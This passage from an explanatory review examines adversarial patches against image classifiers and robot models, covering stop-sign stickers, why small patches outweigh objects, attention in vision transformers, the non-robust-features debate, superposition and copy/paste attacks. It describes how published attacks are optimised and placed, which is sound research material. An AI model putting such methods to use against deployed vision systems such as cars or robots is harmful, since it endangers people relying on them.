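By 2019 these experiments had shown that printing, changing light and a moving viewpoint do not reliably remove the effect. Press reports on the stop signs often treated it as settled that stickers could also fool a car, but that was a separate question. Autoblog (2017) wrote that researchers had found how to "hack self-driving cars" with stickers, and Global News ran the headline *Here’s how scientists convinced self-driving cars that stop signs were speed limit signs*. According to My TechDecisions' *Who Got Hacked This Week?*, the cars "didn't stop" and the researchers had withheld the manufacturers' names.

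The only car in the experiments carried the phone and was driven by a person, so there were no self-driving car manufacturers to name. Morris (2017) was more careful in titling the article *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, because "could" leaves open whether anyone had tried.

Eykholt and colleagues built both sign classifiers themselves. The first was a small network with three convolutional layers, trained on the 17 most common signs in an American collection of 47. It was 91% accurate on ordinary test signs. The second, which was 95.7% accurate, was trained on a German collection in which the group had replaced the stop signs with American ones, because they had no German stop sign to photograph. They had full access to both networks and left black-box attacks, which are made without that access, as an open question.

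The researchers cropped each picture by hand to match the ones used to design the stickers. When they later cropped the abstract-art signs more loosely, with most of the sign still in view, the share of pictures labeled as the chosen speed limit fell to 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second. But the classifiers still mislabeled 90% and 100% of them, respectively. These overall error rates matter more for safety, because a car that misses a stop sign is dangerous whatever it detects instead.

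A car also needs a detector to find the sign, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed that these attacks would work on detectors. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to classify frames at intervals and take a majority vote. Stickers that succeed in 84.8% of frames would probably determine the majority result, but that figure comes from hand-cropped frames and a classifier built for the experiment. They did not test a classifier connected to a car's steering or brakes.

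## Why can a small patch outweigh the object beside it?

Brown and colleagues suggested that their toaster sticker outweighed the banana because of how engineers train classifiers. A training photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn which object is the most "salient", or prominent. A computed pattern can be more salient than any real object, even a real toaster.

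"Salient" could mean that the patch contributes more to the winning score than the object does, or that the network's output is most sensitive to the patch's pixels. Researchers have tested both ideas, and the evidence for the first is much better.

### Averaging strong and weak evidence

By its last layers, a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 has reduced an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a 7 × 7 grid of 49 cells. Each cell holds one activation for each feature and mainly describes the part of the picture around it. The network averages each feature over the 49 cells, a step called global average pooling, and computes the label scores from those averages.

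Suppose, as an invented example, that one feature counts as evidence for "banana" and another counts equally as evidence for "toaster". The banana fills 20 cells and activates its feature at 5 in each. The patch fills 4 cells and activates the toaster feature at 40 in each. Everything else is zero, so the averages are

banana: 20 × 5 / 49 = 2.04

toaster: 4 × 40 / 49 = 3.27

The patch produces the higher score although it covers only 8% of the grid and the banana covers 41%. If these were the only two scores, softmax would give "toaster" a probability of 77%. The average doesn't show whether the evidence came from a few cells or many, and the usual activation functions set no upper limit on a single cell. VGG16, the network in the banana demonstration, uses further weighted sums instead of this average, so the arithmetic doesn't describe it exactly. But one very large activation can also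 outweigh many moderate ones in a weighted sum.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, looked for such large activations in ResNet-50. They put patches covering 5% of the image at random positions and measured the size (L2 norm) of each cell's list of activations. They divided the size of the change at the patch by the average norm in the unaltered image. This ratio grew with depth, from 1.05 after the first of four groups of layers to 1.80 after the second, 2.98 after the third and 3.39 in the final grid. The patch's effect was less extreme than in the invented example.

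A ratio of about 3 can be enough, because a patch can both raise the target's score and lower the correct label's score. Yu and colleagues estimated that the ratio had to exceed 2.2 for a patch to outweigh the object, and the ratio was above 2.2 in 99.2% of the images they tested. Their estimate assumes that the activations match the label weights as closely as possible, which real networks don't achieve.

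The strong activations stay near the patch because each cell depends mostly on the pixels close to its centre. In theory a deep cell can draw on a large part of the picture, but a pixel's influence falls off with distance, roughly in a bell curve. A patch beside the banana therefore has little effect on the banana's cells and has to change the classification through the few cells it controls. *PatchGuard* (2020), a defence that uses networks whose cells each depend on only a small area, relies on the same constraint.

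Large activations could still be a side effect of the attack rather than the cause of the error. To test this, Yu and colleagues added a step at many layers that shrinks a cell's activations whenever their norm exceeds the average for that layer. In the invented example the average is 5.3, so this cap would cut the patch's score from 3.27 to 0.43 and leave the banana's at 2.04. In their experiment, the cap raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 58.6%, even though the attacker had optimised the patch against the capped network. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.1% to 72.4%.

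This is good evidence that oversized activations cause much of the failure. They don't explain all of it, since the patch still lowered the capped network's accuracy by about 14 points. The cap failed to protect one photograph of chocolate sauce, for example. Yu and colleagues thought that the sauce had too little texture to produce strong activations, so even a weakened patch could outweigh it.

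### How attention spreads a local change

In a vision transformer, a patch's influence can reach the whole image in one step, through a mechanism called attention. For each tile of the image, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares tile i's query with tile j's key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives a match score qᵢ·kⱼ. Softmax turns the match scores into weights, and the tile's new activations are a weighted sum of all the values. Leaving out a scaling constant, this is

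xᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

A 224-by-224-pixel image has 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. If all the match scores are equal, each tile gets 0.5% of the weight. If a patch fills one tile and raises its match score 8 points above the rest, that tile gets 94%. If this happens for every query, every tile's new activations come mostly from the patch.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explained in *Give Me Your Attention* how one tile can match every query. In trained transformers, the queries tend to lie close together, and the keys form another cluster some distance away. Moving one tile's key towards the queries can make it the best match for most of them.

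Standard gradient attacks make little use of this weakness. When softmax has given nearly all the weight to a few tiles, small changes in the match scores barely alter the weights, so the gradient through the weights is tiny. In the models Lovisotto and colleagues measured, it was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. They therefore optimised the match scores directly. Patches covering 0.5% of the image then reduced a vision transformer's accuracy to as little as 0%, and cut the average precision of DETR, a detector that uses attention, to less than 3 out of 100.

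Comparing transformers with convolutional networks is harder, because differences in training also affect the results. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, used the same procedure to train ResNet-50 and DeiT-small, a transformer of similar size. They attacked photographs that both models classified correctly, making a new patch for each photograph and counting any wrong label as a success. A patch filling one tile fooled ResNet-50 in 30.6% of cases and DeiT-small in 61.5%. With two such patches, the rates were 59.3% and 95.4%.

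The transformer was more robust to ordinary damage, such as noise and blur. When Gu and colleagues damaged 96 of the 196 tiles this way, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of the photographs and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%. They concluded that attention helps a network ignore damaged tiles but also gives an attacker a way to make one tile dominate.

Their other tests suggest that the weakness comes from attention rather than from cutting the image into tiles. MLP-Mixer, which uses tiles but no attention, mislabelled 31.4% of cases, about the same as ResNet-50. Swin transformers, which restrict attention to small neighbourhoods, were about as robust as convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues also made DeiT harder to fool by dividing the match scores by a constant before softmax, which evens out the weights. Dividing by 2 in the example above would cut the patch's share from 94% to 22%.

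The one-tile patches had an advantage because each lined up exactly with a tile. Patches that straddled several tiles fooled DeiT-small in 47.9% of cases, still more than for ResNet-50. Moving a finished patch by one pixel made it almost useless. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) treats this sensitivity as specific to transformers, but Gu and colleagues found it on ResNet-50 too. Gu's team optimised each patch for one photograph and one position, so the result doesn't apply to patches trained to work in many places.

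Vulnerability depends on the type of attack as well. *Patch-Fool* (2022) also found transformers more vulnerable to an attack aimed at their attention, but reported that which type of model is more vulnerable seems to depend on how many pixels the attacker changes and by how much.

The most direct measurements of how attention spreads a patch's effect come from robotics. *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacks world action models, which learn to predict how a scene will change and use those predictions to control a robot. Their encoder first compresses the camera images into a grid of activations. The attack replaces a fixed region, about 6.5% of the input, with a patch optimised to change the encoder's output as much as possible.

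Lu and colleagues measured what share of the squared change in the encoder's activations lay outside the patch's own region. The share was less than 1% before the encoder's attention layer, 71% after it and 79% in the final output. With a random patch of the same size, the share in the final output was only 1.3%.

To test whether attention caused the spread, they then reran the patched images with the attention weights from the clean images. This removed about two thirds of the change in the encoder's output and in the robot's intended movements. Restoring the clean values instead removed about as much. Either restoration works because attention multiplies weights by values. Suppose a tile has a weight of 0.01 and a value of 1, so it contributes 0.01. Raising only the weight to 0.5 gives 0.5, and raising only the value to 40 gives 0.4, but raising both gives 20, so looking at the weights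 alone would miss most of the effect.

In simulation, the patch reduced one model's success rate from 97.65% to 0% across 40 tasks, while a random patch left it at 81.45%. On a real robot arm that had to put a banana in a bowl, the rate fell from 92% to 0%. But the patch's effect depended on its position, and when Lu and colleagues moved it to another corner of the view in simulation, the robot again succeeded at least 93.5% of the time. The encoder is also not a classifier, so its figures don't measure how much of a classifier's error comes from attention.

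### What attention maps can establish

If a patch outweighs the object beside it because it is the most salient thing in the picture, a map of the regions that most influence the network's output should highlight the patch. Experiments have given conflicting results, partly because researchers use "attention" for several different measurements.

In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) put a patch in a corner of each image, away from the main object, covering 2% of the image. Even when they allowed only valid pixel colours, Inception v3 gave the target label in 74.1% of tests. They then used the gradient to adjust the whole image until the network gave the original label again, and looked for the area that had changed most. It overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases, compared with about 2.7% for an area chosen at random. For example, when they changed the label of one image from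 "iPod" back to sports car, the adjustments strengthened the front of the car and left the patch almost unchanged.

Gu and colleagues found that the pixel with the largest gradient lay inside a one-tile patch in about 10% of cases on DeiT-small, a transformer, but in only 0.25% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, used another method, Grad-CAM. It multiplies each activation in a cell by that feature's average effect on a chosen label's score, adds up the results and discards negative totals. Their patches were so faint that people picked out the altered image in only 4.2% of comparisons. The highest point on the map lay outside the patch in 53.7% of cases on ResNet-50 and in more than 70% on the other three models, reaching 81.3% on a Swin transformer. However, the patches covered 14% of the image, so a random point would have been outside 86% of the time.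 The highest point therefore fell on the patch more often than chance would predict, although Dutta and Zhang had also used Grad-CAM to decide where to put the patch.

By contrast, Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, reported that a patch on a face drew "nearly all" of the model's attention. Their map shows the sum of the squared activations in each cell, which is the square of the norm that Yu and colleagues measured. They based this finding on example pictures and gave no overall number.

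These methods would produce very different maps of the invented banana example, even though the network and its decision are the same:

| Map | Each banana cell | Each patch cell |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a one-unit change on the gap between the scores | 1/49 | 1/49 |
| Grad-CAM for "toaster" | 0 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM for "banana" | 0.10 | 0 |
| Squared activations | 25 | 1,600 |

The first row is the same for both because raising a banana activation by one narrows the gap as much as lowering a patch activation by one. A gradient map can therefore miss a patch that supplies most of the evidence. This could reconcile Karmon and colleagues' result with the large norms Yu and colleagues found using the same attack on a different network.

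Grad-CAM highlights the patch or the original object, depending on which label it is computed for. Dutta and Zhang's map uses the image's correct label, which favours the original object. Squaring the activations favours the patch, because a patch cell that contributes 8 times as much as a banana cell then looks 64 times as important.

A map can show where a network's activations are strong or where its output is sensitive, but not what caused the label. To find the cause, researchers have to change something inside the network and measure how the output changes, as Yu and colleagues did with the cap and Lu and colleagues did by restoring clean attention.

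### Where the patch sits

A patch's position matters even though average pooling treats every cell alike, because the patch can cover part of the object. In the invented example, moving the patch onto four of the banana's cells lowers the banana's score from 2.04 to 1.63 and leaves the toaster's at 3.27.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) measured how a patch's position affects its success against ResNet-50. They pasted ten published patches into ImageNet photographs at three sizes, moving each patch two pixels at a time, and recorded more than 100 million predictions in a dataset called PatchMap. Any wrong label counted as a success. A patch designed to produce the label "plate" and covering 5% of the image succeeded 39% of the time at random positions, but 84% of the photographs had at least one position where it worked.

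Even when they shrank this patch to 10 by 10 pixels, it fooled the network in at least one position on 69% of the photographs. A patch that size covers 0.2% of the image, not the 2% given in the paper. There were thousands of positions to try, so some of these successes probably come from photographs that the network had only just classified correctly, where almost any change could alter the label.

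In the examples Kimhi and colleagues show, the most damaging positions were mostly on the object, although much of the object was not especially vulnerable. They therefore used a separate model to find the object and placed the patch over it. In their detailed results, this raised the success rate by 2 to 7 percentage points compared with random placement, less than the 8 points given in the paper's summary. Any wrong label counted as a success, so the gain may come as much from hiding the object as from adding evidence for something else.

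A patch's position can also matter for reasons unrelated to covering the object. Gu and colleagues found that patches fooled ResNet most often near the centre of the image, even when the main object was in a corner. They suggested that central pixels affect more of the network's units than pixels near the edge. DeiT, whose attention links all the tiles, was about equally vulnerable wherever the patch was placed.

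## Do patches exploit real patterns in the data or accidents of the model?

A patch can outweigh the object beside it by producing very large activations or by drawing most of a transformer's attention. Neither mechanism shows whether the network is responding to a pattern that also helps it label ordinary photographs or to a flaw in that one trained network. Researchers have debated this since 2019, but nearly all their experiments use small perturbations, so the findings don't automatically apply to patches.

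### Features that a faint change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues started the dispute by separating useful features that withstand an attack from those that don't. They measure usefulness by the average of y · f(x), where y is the label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the feature's value, scaled to a variance of 1. A feature is ρ-useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, where ρ > 0

It is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the most damaging change an attacker may make:

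E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where γ > 0 and the minimum is over all δ in Δ(x)

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes that the attacker may make to x, usually all changes below a certain size. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.9 for a feature measuring the shape of an animal's ears and 0.3 for one measuring a faint texture in its fur. If the attacker can lower the first average by 0.2 and the second by 0.5, the worst-case averages are 0.7 and −0.2. The ears still indicate the right animal, but the texture, which was useful evidence in the original photographs, now indicates the wrong one.

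Standard training rewards a network for using both features. A method called adversarial training instead minimises

E[max L(x + δ, y)]

which is the average loss L after the worst allowed change to each image. This discourages the network from relying on the texture.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful, non-robust features. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels. For each training image, they chose a new label, usually a wrong one, and computed a small perturbation that made the network give that label. They then stored the altered image under the new label. To a person, the new training set looks full of mistakes, such as an obvious bird labelled "cat".

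They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the old network, the new one would have learned nothing from them that helped it classify ordinary photographs.

One version of the experiment used random new labels. The other used a fixed rule, such as shifting each class to the next, so that every bird was labeled "cat" and every deer "dog". Both versions were also repeated on a reduced form of ImageNet.

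| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary reduced-ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The shifted labels are the harder test because the visible content is consistently misleading. A network that learned from the visible birds would label real birds "cat" and score close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the new network had to learn a good deal from the perturbations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and obtained 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones.

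Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from a training set. They adjusted an unrelated image until its last-layer activations in an adversarially trained network matched those of a chosen photograph. Standard training on such images produced a partly robust network. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, this network was 42.2% accurate under attacks that could change each pixel by 3/255 of its range, compared with 3.7% for a network given standard training on the original images. When attacks could change each pixel by 8/255, its accuracy was 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network achieved 61.6%.

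The theory also explains why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

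*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) argues that non-robust features can mislead a network even in unaltered photographs, and identifies ordinary test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones.

### Adversarial examples that are "just bugs"

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using such features. The method looks for a small perturbation that minimises

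L(f, x, y_target) + E[L(fᵢ, x, y)]

where f is the attacked network and the fᵢ are ten others of the same design, trained from different random starting points. The first term pushes f towards the target label. The second keeps the other networks on the correct one, so the perturbation has to exploit something peculiar to f.

This worked almost as well as the standard attack on f, with a success rate of 98.6% compared with 99.6%. But only 0.8% of the examples transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The new network learned these labels from the visible objects, such as birds labelled "cat", so it gave the shifted label to 75.9% of ordinary photographs and the correct label to only 2.5%.

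Nakkiran used a toy example to show where such bugs can come from. He trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values ran from about −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. But a ResNet18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. The images contained no fragile pattern to learn, so the weakness came from overfitting.

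Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all. They argued that fixing the bugs would therefore not make networks robust. They also argued that Nakkiran's result supports the link between features and transfer, because the perturbations that did not transfer also taught the new network nothing useful.

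They added that networks trained on their own shifted labels relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content. That isn't true of every attack. In one of Nakkiran's tests with standard perturbations, the new network labeled 23.7% of ordinary photographs correctly and gave 40.4% the shifted label, so the visible content had more influence.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a different concern, that a perturbation may also slightly strengthen robust features. Suppose a feature f(x) is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by 0.1. If each image gets a new label y, 1 for cat or −1 for dog, at random, the feature starts out unrelated to the labels. Pushing every image towards its new label raises the average of y · f(x) from 0 to 0.1, and a network can learn from that correlation.

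Goh measured this leakage with a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. Trained on the images with random labels, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, above the 10% expected from guessing. The total for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, so leakage could explain a larger share of it than Goh's comparison with 88% implies. The 88% matches the result for the reduced ImageNet. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since more complex robust features could leak too.

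Goh's classifier scored 6.81% with shifted labels, so there was no sign of leakage. Engstrom and colleagues said they had designed the shifted version partly to avoid leakage. In the example above, the robust feature of a dog relabelled "cat" moves only from −1 to −0.9, so a network that relies on it still learns the wrong answer. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features than the 63.3% result.

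Nakkiran objected to the definition of non-robust features used by Ilyas and colleagues. He argued that every robust feature has a non-robust twin that gives the same values on all real data, so by this definition every collection of photographs has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition includes robust features with a useless, fragile term added, but argue that such features could not produce their results. The attack would reverse only the useless term, and the new network would learn to connect the robust part with the wrong label.

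Another participant, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was simply copying the old one, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that it could not be copying the weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. They agreed that it copies features, but pointed out that the copied features would help with real photographs only if they were predictive there.

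### How common are bugs?

Crawford and colleagues measured how often a standard attack relies on real patterns in the data and how often it relies on accidents of the model. They trained four more copies of the attacked network and compared the copies' average output before and after the perturbation. They divided this difference by the typical difference in output between ordinary images with the original label and ordinary images with the label the attack produced. A score near 1 means the copies also respond to the change as if the object were different, while a score near 0 means the change affects only the attacked network.

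On CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1 when each pixel could change by up to 1/255 of its range. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs are apparently easier to reach with tiny changes, while attacks allowed larger changes mostly use patterns that all the copies have learned.

This method treats agreement between copies of a network as a sign of a real pattern in the data. That is reasonable if the copies share only what they learned from the data, but they could also share a weakness in how they store features.

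### Useful to a classifier, but to anything else?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are. Ilyas and colleagues had tested them only by training networks to predict labels. Li and colleagues also tested them with three methods that learn from images without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden parts of an image, or removing noise.

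Researchers made two training sets, one containing mainly robust features and the other mainly non-robust ones. They trained a network on each set with each of several methods, added a simple classifier on top, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more labels, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134.

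Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs trained to predict labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

The relabelling experiment still shows that the perturbations contain information about ordinary photographs. But this information seems to be of little use except for predicting labels, which suggests that it has less to do with what makes something a bird than the word "feature" implies. The toaster sticker was used against networks trained on labels, so it could have exploited shortcuts of this kind.

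### When stored features interfere

Superposition is another possible explanation. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store more features than they had dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. When most features are absent from most inputs, the network can fit extra directions that aren't at right angles to each other, because the overlaps seldom matter. With five features and two dimensions, the directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

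The network measures a feature by how far the activations extend in its direction. Suppose one feature points along the horizontal axis and is absent from the input. Its two neighbours are both present at strength 1, and their directions are (0.31, 0.95) and (0.31, −0.95). Their vertical parts cancel, so they sum to (0.62, 0). The network therefore measures the absent feature at 0.62 instead of 0.

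A network can suppress small false readings by subtracting a constant and setting negative results to zero. If the constant is 0.4, a single neighbour's reading of 0.31 has no effect, but two neighbours together produce 0.62, which leaves 0.22 after the subtraction. Ordinary photographs may rarely contain both neighbours, but an attacker can activate them together. In a larger network, the attacker can combine many weak overlaps. If 200 features each overlap the target by 0.1, activating each at 0.05 gives the target a reading of 1.

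In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this idea in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often features were present. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to small perturbations, though vulnerability dipped when features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

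Evidence from a real image classifier is less direct, because Gorton and Lewis could neither control nor directly measure superposition in ResNet18. They instead trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild ResNet18's activations from a few features at a time. This worked better for adversarially trained versions, which suggests that their features overlapped less. A many-step attack also raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, but with a one-step attack the number was only 128.

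Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more precise prediction. In their simplest network, a matrix W compresses the input, and a direction w for each label reads the result. The most efficient way to move an image from label j to label k is a perturbation

δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

which changes each input value according to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the two labels. Perturbations found by a standard attack had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the network had as many dimensions as labels, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

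The same experiments suggest that attacks may also transfer because the data led both networks to store their features with the same overlaps. When Stevinson and colleagues let the input features vary independently, networks arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When they made the features occur together in a fixed pattern, different networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Transfer alone therefore can't show that an attack uses a fragile pattern in the data, although Crawford and colleagues' measure relies on that inference.

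In image classifiers, the explanation worked best when Stevinson and colleagues created heavy superposition. They forced a vision transformer to represent CIFAR-10's ten labels in two dimensions, and the overlaps between labels then predicted an attack's side effects on the other labels with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Stronger regularisation, a common constraint on the size of the weights, raised the correlation again without forcing the labels into fewer dimensions. They concluded that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

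The two theories may describe the same weakness at different points. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a small network 30 strong features to represent robust ones and 70 weak features to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, leaving fewer to fit in. But the experiment's design made this outcome likely. No weak feature exceeded 0.2, while the attack could change an input by a tenth of the average input's size, or roughly 1 with the published settings. An attacker could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, so the network had little reason to keep it.

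### Do people respond to the same patterns?

Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust features incomprehensible to humans. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, had already tested whether people respond to adversarial changes. They optimised each change against ten networks, to which they had added a layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. They showed the images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

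Worse performance could simply mean that the change had spoiled the picture, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed images with the same change added upside down. Another condition tested whether the change could steer people's choices when neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". The adversarial changes influenced people's answers, but they were large enough to see, at up to 32 brightness levels in most conditions and 40 in the one with no correct answer. With unlimited time, people were still expected to recognise the original object.

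In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess how a network had labeled adversarial images. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 images that an evolutionary algorithm had created to fool a network into classifying them as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each image, they chose between the network's label and one taken at random from the other images. Across eight experiments with several kinds of adversarial image, people could anticipate the network's labels.

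*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputed this interpretation. It found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly across images and participants. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial properties such as colour, which was easier because they had few answers to choose from. When the experimenters controlled for this and other details of the design, agreement fell almost to chance. Even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label, people seldom chose that label if the other options shared the image's superficial features.

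Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reported that subtle changes to images can affect people too. "Incomprehensible" is therefore too strong if it means that people are wholly insensitive to these patterns. But a slight influence on a forced choice is a much weaker effect than recognising a cat in the perturbation, and people given time still recognise the original object.

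There may also be no sharp line between robust and non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with meaningful ones. Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on images made from robust features learned non-robust features again, which is compatible with this argument.

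### What carries over to patches

Whether a feature is robust depends on Δ(x), the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make. An attacker with a patch can make any change, but only in one region. For example, a feature that detects a shiny box with two slots in the top is robust in the usual experiments, because they allow only faint changes, which can't create such a box. An attacker with a patch can draw one. A network that relied only on features people understand could therefore still be vulnerable to patches, and an attacker who can draw anything has less need to use faint patterns.

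Elsayed and colleagues noted that the toaster sticker has features that look toaster-like to people, and that adversarial examples optimised over more models or viewpoints sometimes look more meaningful. But they knew the intended label, which makes a resemblance easier to see. A fairer test would be to ask people who didn't know it to choose among several labels, including other shiny kitchen appliances.

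Indirect evidence also suggests that the usual way of making a patch filters out many bugs. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. Images from a standard attack kept the target label 95.1% of the time, while those made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to their original label 85.7% of the time. EOT optimises a patch to survive similar changes, so bugs of this kind would rarely help the patch. Training on several models at once, as Brown and colleagues did, should filter out more.

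A pattern that survives a change of view may still fail on other models, as Thys and colleagues found with their person-hiding patches. And some patches don't have to survive a change of view at all. Gu and colleagues' one-tile patches, which failed after a shift of a single pixel, behave much more like accidents of the model.

The toaster sticker also worked better than a photograph of a real toaster. This may be because the sticker contains more of what the network uses to recognise toasters than any real toaster does. Another possible reason is interference, and the large activations that Yu and colleagues measured could make it worse. If both neighbours in the pentagon have a strength of 3 instead of 1, the reading for the absent feature is 1.85, and subtracting 0.4 leaves most of it. But this applies a toy calculation to a real network, and the superposition experiments tested only small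 perturbations.

A patch that works in many scenes and on models it wasn't designed for probably relies mainly on exaggerated versions of patterns learned from the data, perhaps with help from interference, while one that works only on one model, in one image and at one position is more likely to exploit an accident.

The relabelling experiment would need changes to answer this question for patches. If every image labelled "toaster" carried the same sticker, a new network could learn to recognise the sticker and nothing about toasters. Researchers would need many different patches for each label. They can also paste part of an ordinary photograph into a scene and check whether it causes the same error as a computed patch.

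## What can a patch reveal about one network's associations?

If a patch exaggerates something that a network learned from its training photographs, the pattern may be a clue to what that was. Several groups have used patches this way to find unexpected links between a feature and a label. To do this, they first need a pattern that a person can describe.

### Patches that people can describe

A patch optimised pixel by pixel rarely shows a recognisable object, because the optimiser sets each pixel to raise the target label's score and isn't rewarded for drawing one. Even with a smoothness penalty, the result is blotches. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) made one such patch, intended to change the label "bee" to "fly". It was full of fine detail but contained no coherent objects.

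They then searched only among pictures that an image generator, BigGAN, can produce. BigGAN turns a list of numbers into a picture through a series of layers. They changed the activations inside the generator instead of editing pixels directly, using an objective close to the one for the toaster sticker. Each change alters a whole part of the picture at once, so the resulting patches contain shapes that people can name.

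A patch that simply depicts a fly would reveal little, so some versions added penalties to "disguise" it. The penalties favoured patches that a network trained to spot generated images rated as realistic, and that a classifier confidently gave a label other than the target.

Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the method on a ResNet50, using patches that covered a sixteenth of the image. For each version, they collected 250 patches that the network did not classify as the target class on their own. The pixel-by-pixel version was the least effective. With ordinary photographs of the target class shrunk to patch size, the network gave that class an average probability of only 0.24%.

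They also printed the ten best of another 100 patches and photographed each one beside nine objects. The target's probability varied widely, averaging 31% with a standard deviation of 32 points.

### Checking the description with a real object

The generator's patch for changing "bee" to "fly" contained coloured circles. This suggested that the network would mistake a bee with coloured circles for a fly, but the network could also have been responding to something in the patch that people overlook, such as a non-robust feature. To find out, Casper and colleagues pasted a photograph of a traffic light, a real object with coloured circles, onto a picture of a bee. The network's classification changed from "bee" at 55% to "fly" at 97%. Nobody had optimised the traffic light to fool the network, so hidden detail in the computed patch can't explain the change.

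They call this a copy/paste attack. The same method suggested that adding a blue object could change "Indian elephant" to "African elephant".

The evidence is weaker than the bee example suggests. For all but one pair of labels, they tried only ten natural patches. They had 50 photographs for each pair, but showed only the six in which the target label's probability rose most, and gave no success rate for all 50. Even without the patch, the network was also far from certain about the bee.

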